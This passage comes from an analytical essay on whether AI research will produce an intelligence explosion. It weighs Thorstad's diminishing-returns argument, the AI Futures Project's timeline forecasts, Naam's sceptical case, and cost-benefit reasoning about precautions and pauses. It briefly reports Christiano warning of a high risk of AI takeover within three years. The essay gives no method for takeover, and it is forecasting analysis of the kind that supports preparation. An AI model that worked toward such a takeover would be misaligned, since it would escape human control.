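Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find, as they have in drug development. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find because of the problems themselves, not the people working on them, so automated researchers would have the same difficulty. He also expects bottlenecks because some parts of the process, such as search algorithms, may already be close to their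 limits.

Ideas do get harder to find, but this is not enough to prevent an explosion, as Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so companies needed about 18 times as much research, or a little over four doublings, to keep up the same pace. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort thus produced about five doublings of transistors, which makes *r* about 5, far above the 1 needed for acceleration. This doesn't show that AI progress would accelerate, because chips did not design their successors and a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good a researcher. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how much harder ideas become compared with how much research AI adds, as Eth and Davidson argue.

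A bottleneck that limits AI research to ten times its present speed would still allow a decade's progress in a year. Many people would call that a fast takeoff, though Thorstad could reply that it falls short of the singularity hypothesis. He accepts that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to getting "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An explosion also doesn't require a curve like Bostrom's, since Ord identifies a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

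The draft's abstract called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version, Thorstad (2024), calls them "undersupported". If nobody knows how hard improvement is, "undersupported" is the better word, because calling the assumptions implausible requires evidence that improvement is hard.

Thorstad also holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that people should give the hypothesis a very low probability until such evidence arrives. He is right that a specific and dramatic prediction should start with a lower probability than the many alternatives combined. How low it should start is another question about difficulty. In the log-uniform example, with the bottom of the range at 0.01, the chance that *x* is below 1 falls to 1% only if the range covers 200 powers of ten. Someone who gives fast takeoff a probability that low needs other reasons, such as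 bottlenecks or the number of separate conditions that must all hold.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026 because METR had found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. One was Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. When Patel (2026) asked him for more detail in *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance that AI much better than people at almost everything will exist within a year unless developers slow down.

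This forecast assumes that the remaining work may well be small enough for people and AI to finish in a year as research speeds up. Ignorance of the difficulty doesn't refute the forecast, which leaves a two in three chance that superintelligence takes longer. But that ignorance makes it hard to justify putting the chance of finishing in a year at one in three rather than one in ten.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on such AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several methods led them to similar dates for the superhuman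 researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in extra research speed per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
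| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use recent figures from one company. They also share the assumption that the group knows roughly what level of ability is enough, and that reaching it will be no harder than recent progress has been. The group had already had trouble choosing such a level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used METR's time horizon to estimate the compute needed for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers. They acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and switched to measuring how much AI speeds up programmers.

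Their forecasts have also changed a great deal. The group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research by 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. The members were right to change their minds, but if one report can move the date by a year or more, the next may do the same.

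METR's report contains redacted evidence, and Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned it. The report also appeared shortly before a stock market listing in which Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are reasons not to base a confident forecast on a single estimate, though they don't show that METR was wrong.

*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises another reason Patel expects rapid progress. AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous mathematical problems within a few years, because computers can check answers in mathematics and models can practise thousands of times. Patel argues that AI research is similar, so AI will soon match the best human researchers. This assumes that most of the remaining work can be tested quickly. Small experiments can be, but nobody can quickly test whether a new method will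 still work in a training run that takes months.

The main sceptical case of the autumn was *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), by a technology writer who is usually an optimist. Naam calculates that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As Smith summarises the argument, AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, so keeping up the pace would take exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration.

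Naam's forecast assumes that the difficulty of improving AI will keep growing faster than AI's help with the work. Most estimates of *r* for AI are close to 1, which implies that the loop is much closer to sustaining itself than he thinks. METR's report, published after his September essay, is strong evidence against his claim about acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

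Even forecasters who are right about automated research may be wrong about what it will lead to. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) instead expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do almost everything better than people. Measurements of AI research can't settle this disagreement because they don't cover other fields.

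### Preparing without predicting

People can have good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff without being confident that it will happen. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, a precaution that costs a billion dollars and would prevent a hundred billion dollars of damage is worth taking if the chance of that damage is greater than 1%. Forecasters who disagree about whether the chance is 25% or 50% can therefore agree that the precaution is worth taking.

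The burden of proof also depends on whether someone is making a prediction or doing something dangerous. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about fears of AI, begins with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, calculated that it would not, and could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions well. If they had not been able to do the calculation, their ignorance would not have justified going ahead. A developer about to hand AI research over to machines is in a similar position if it can't tell how fast the machines will improve.

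But some precautions are so drastic that whether to take them depends on just how likely disaster is. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow substantially. A long pause would delay any good AI can do, and might fail if some developers carried on. It could be justified if the chance of disaster within a year were 30% but not if it were 1%, so anyone deciding whether to pause still needs some view of how hard improvement will be.

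Less demanding preparations can allow for both a fast takeoff and slower progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast takeoff would allow, and equally bad if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Many preparations would be useful in either case. Smith wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that AI will probably soon be far better than people at most things, even without an intelligence explosion.
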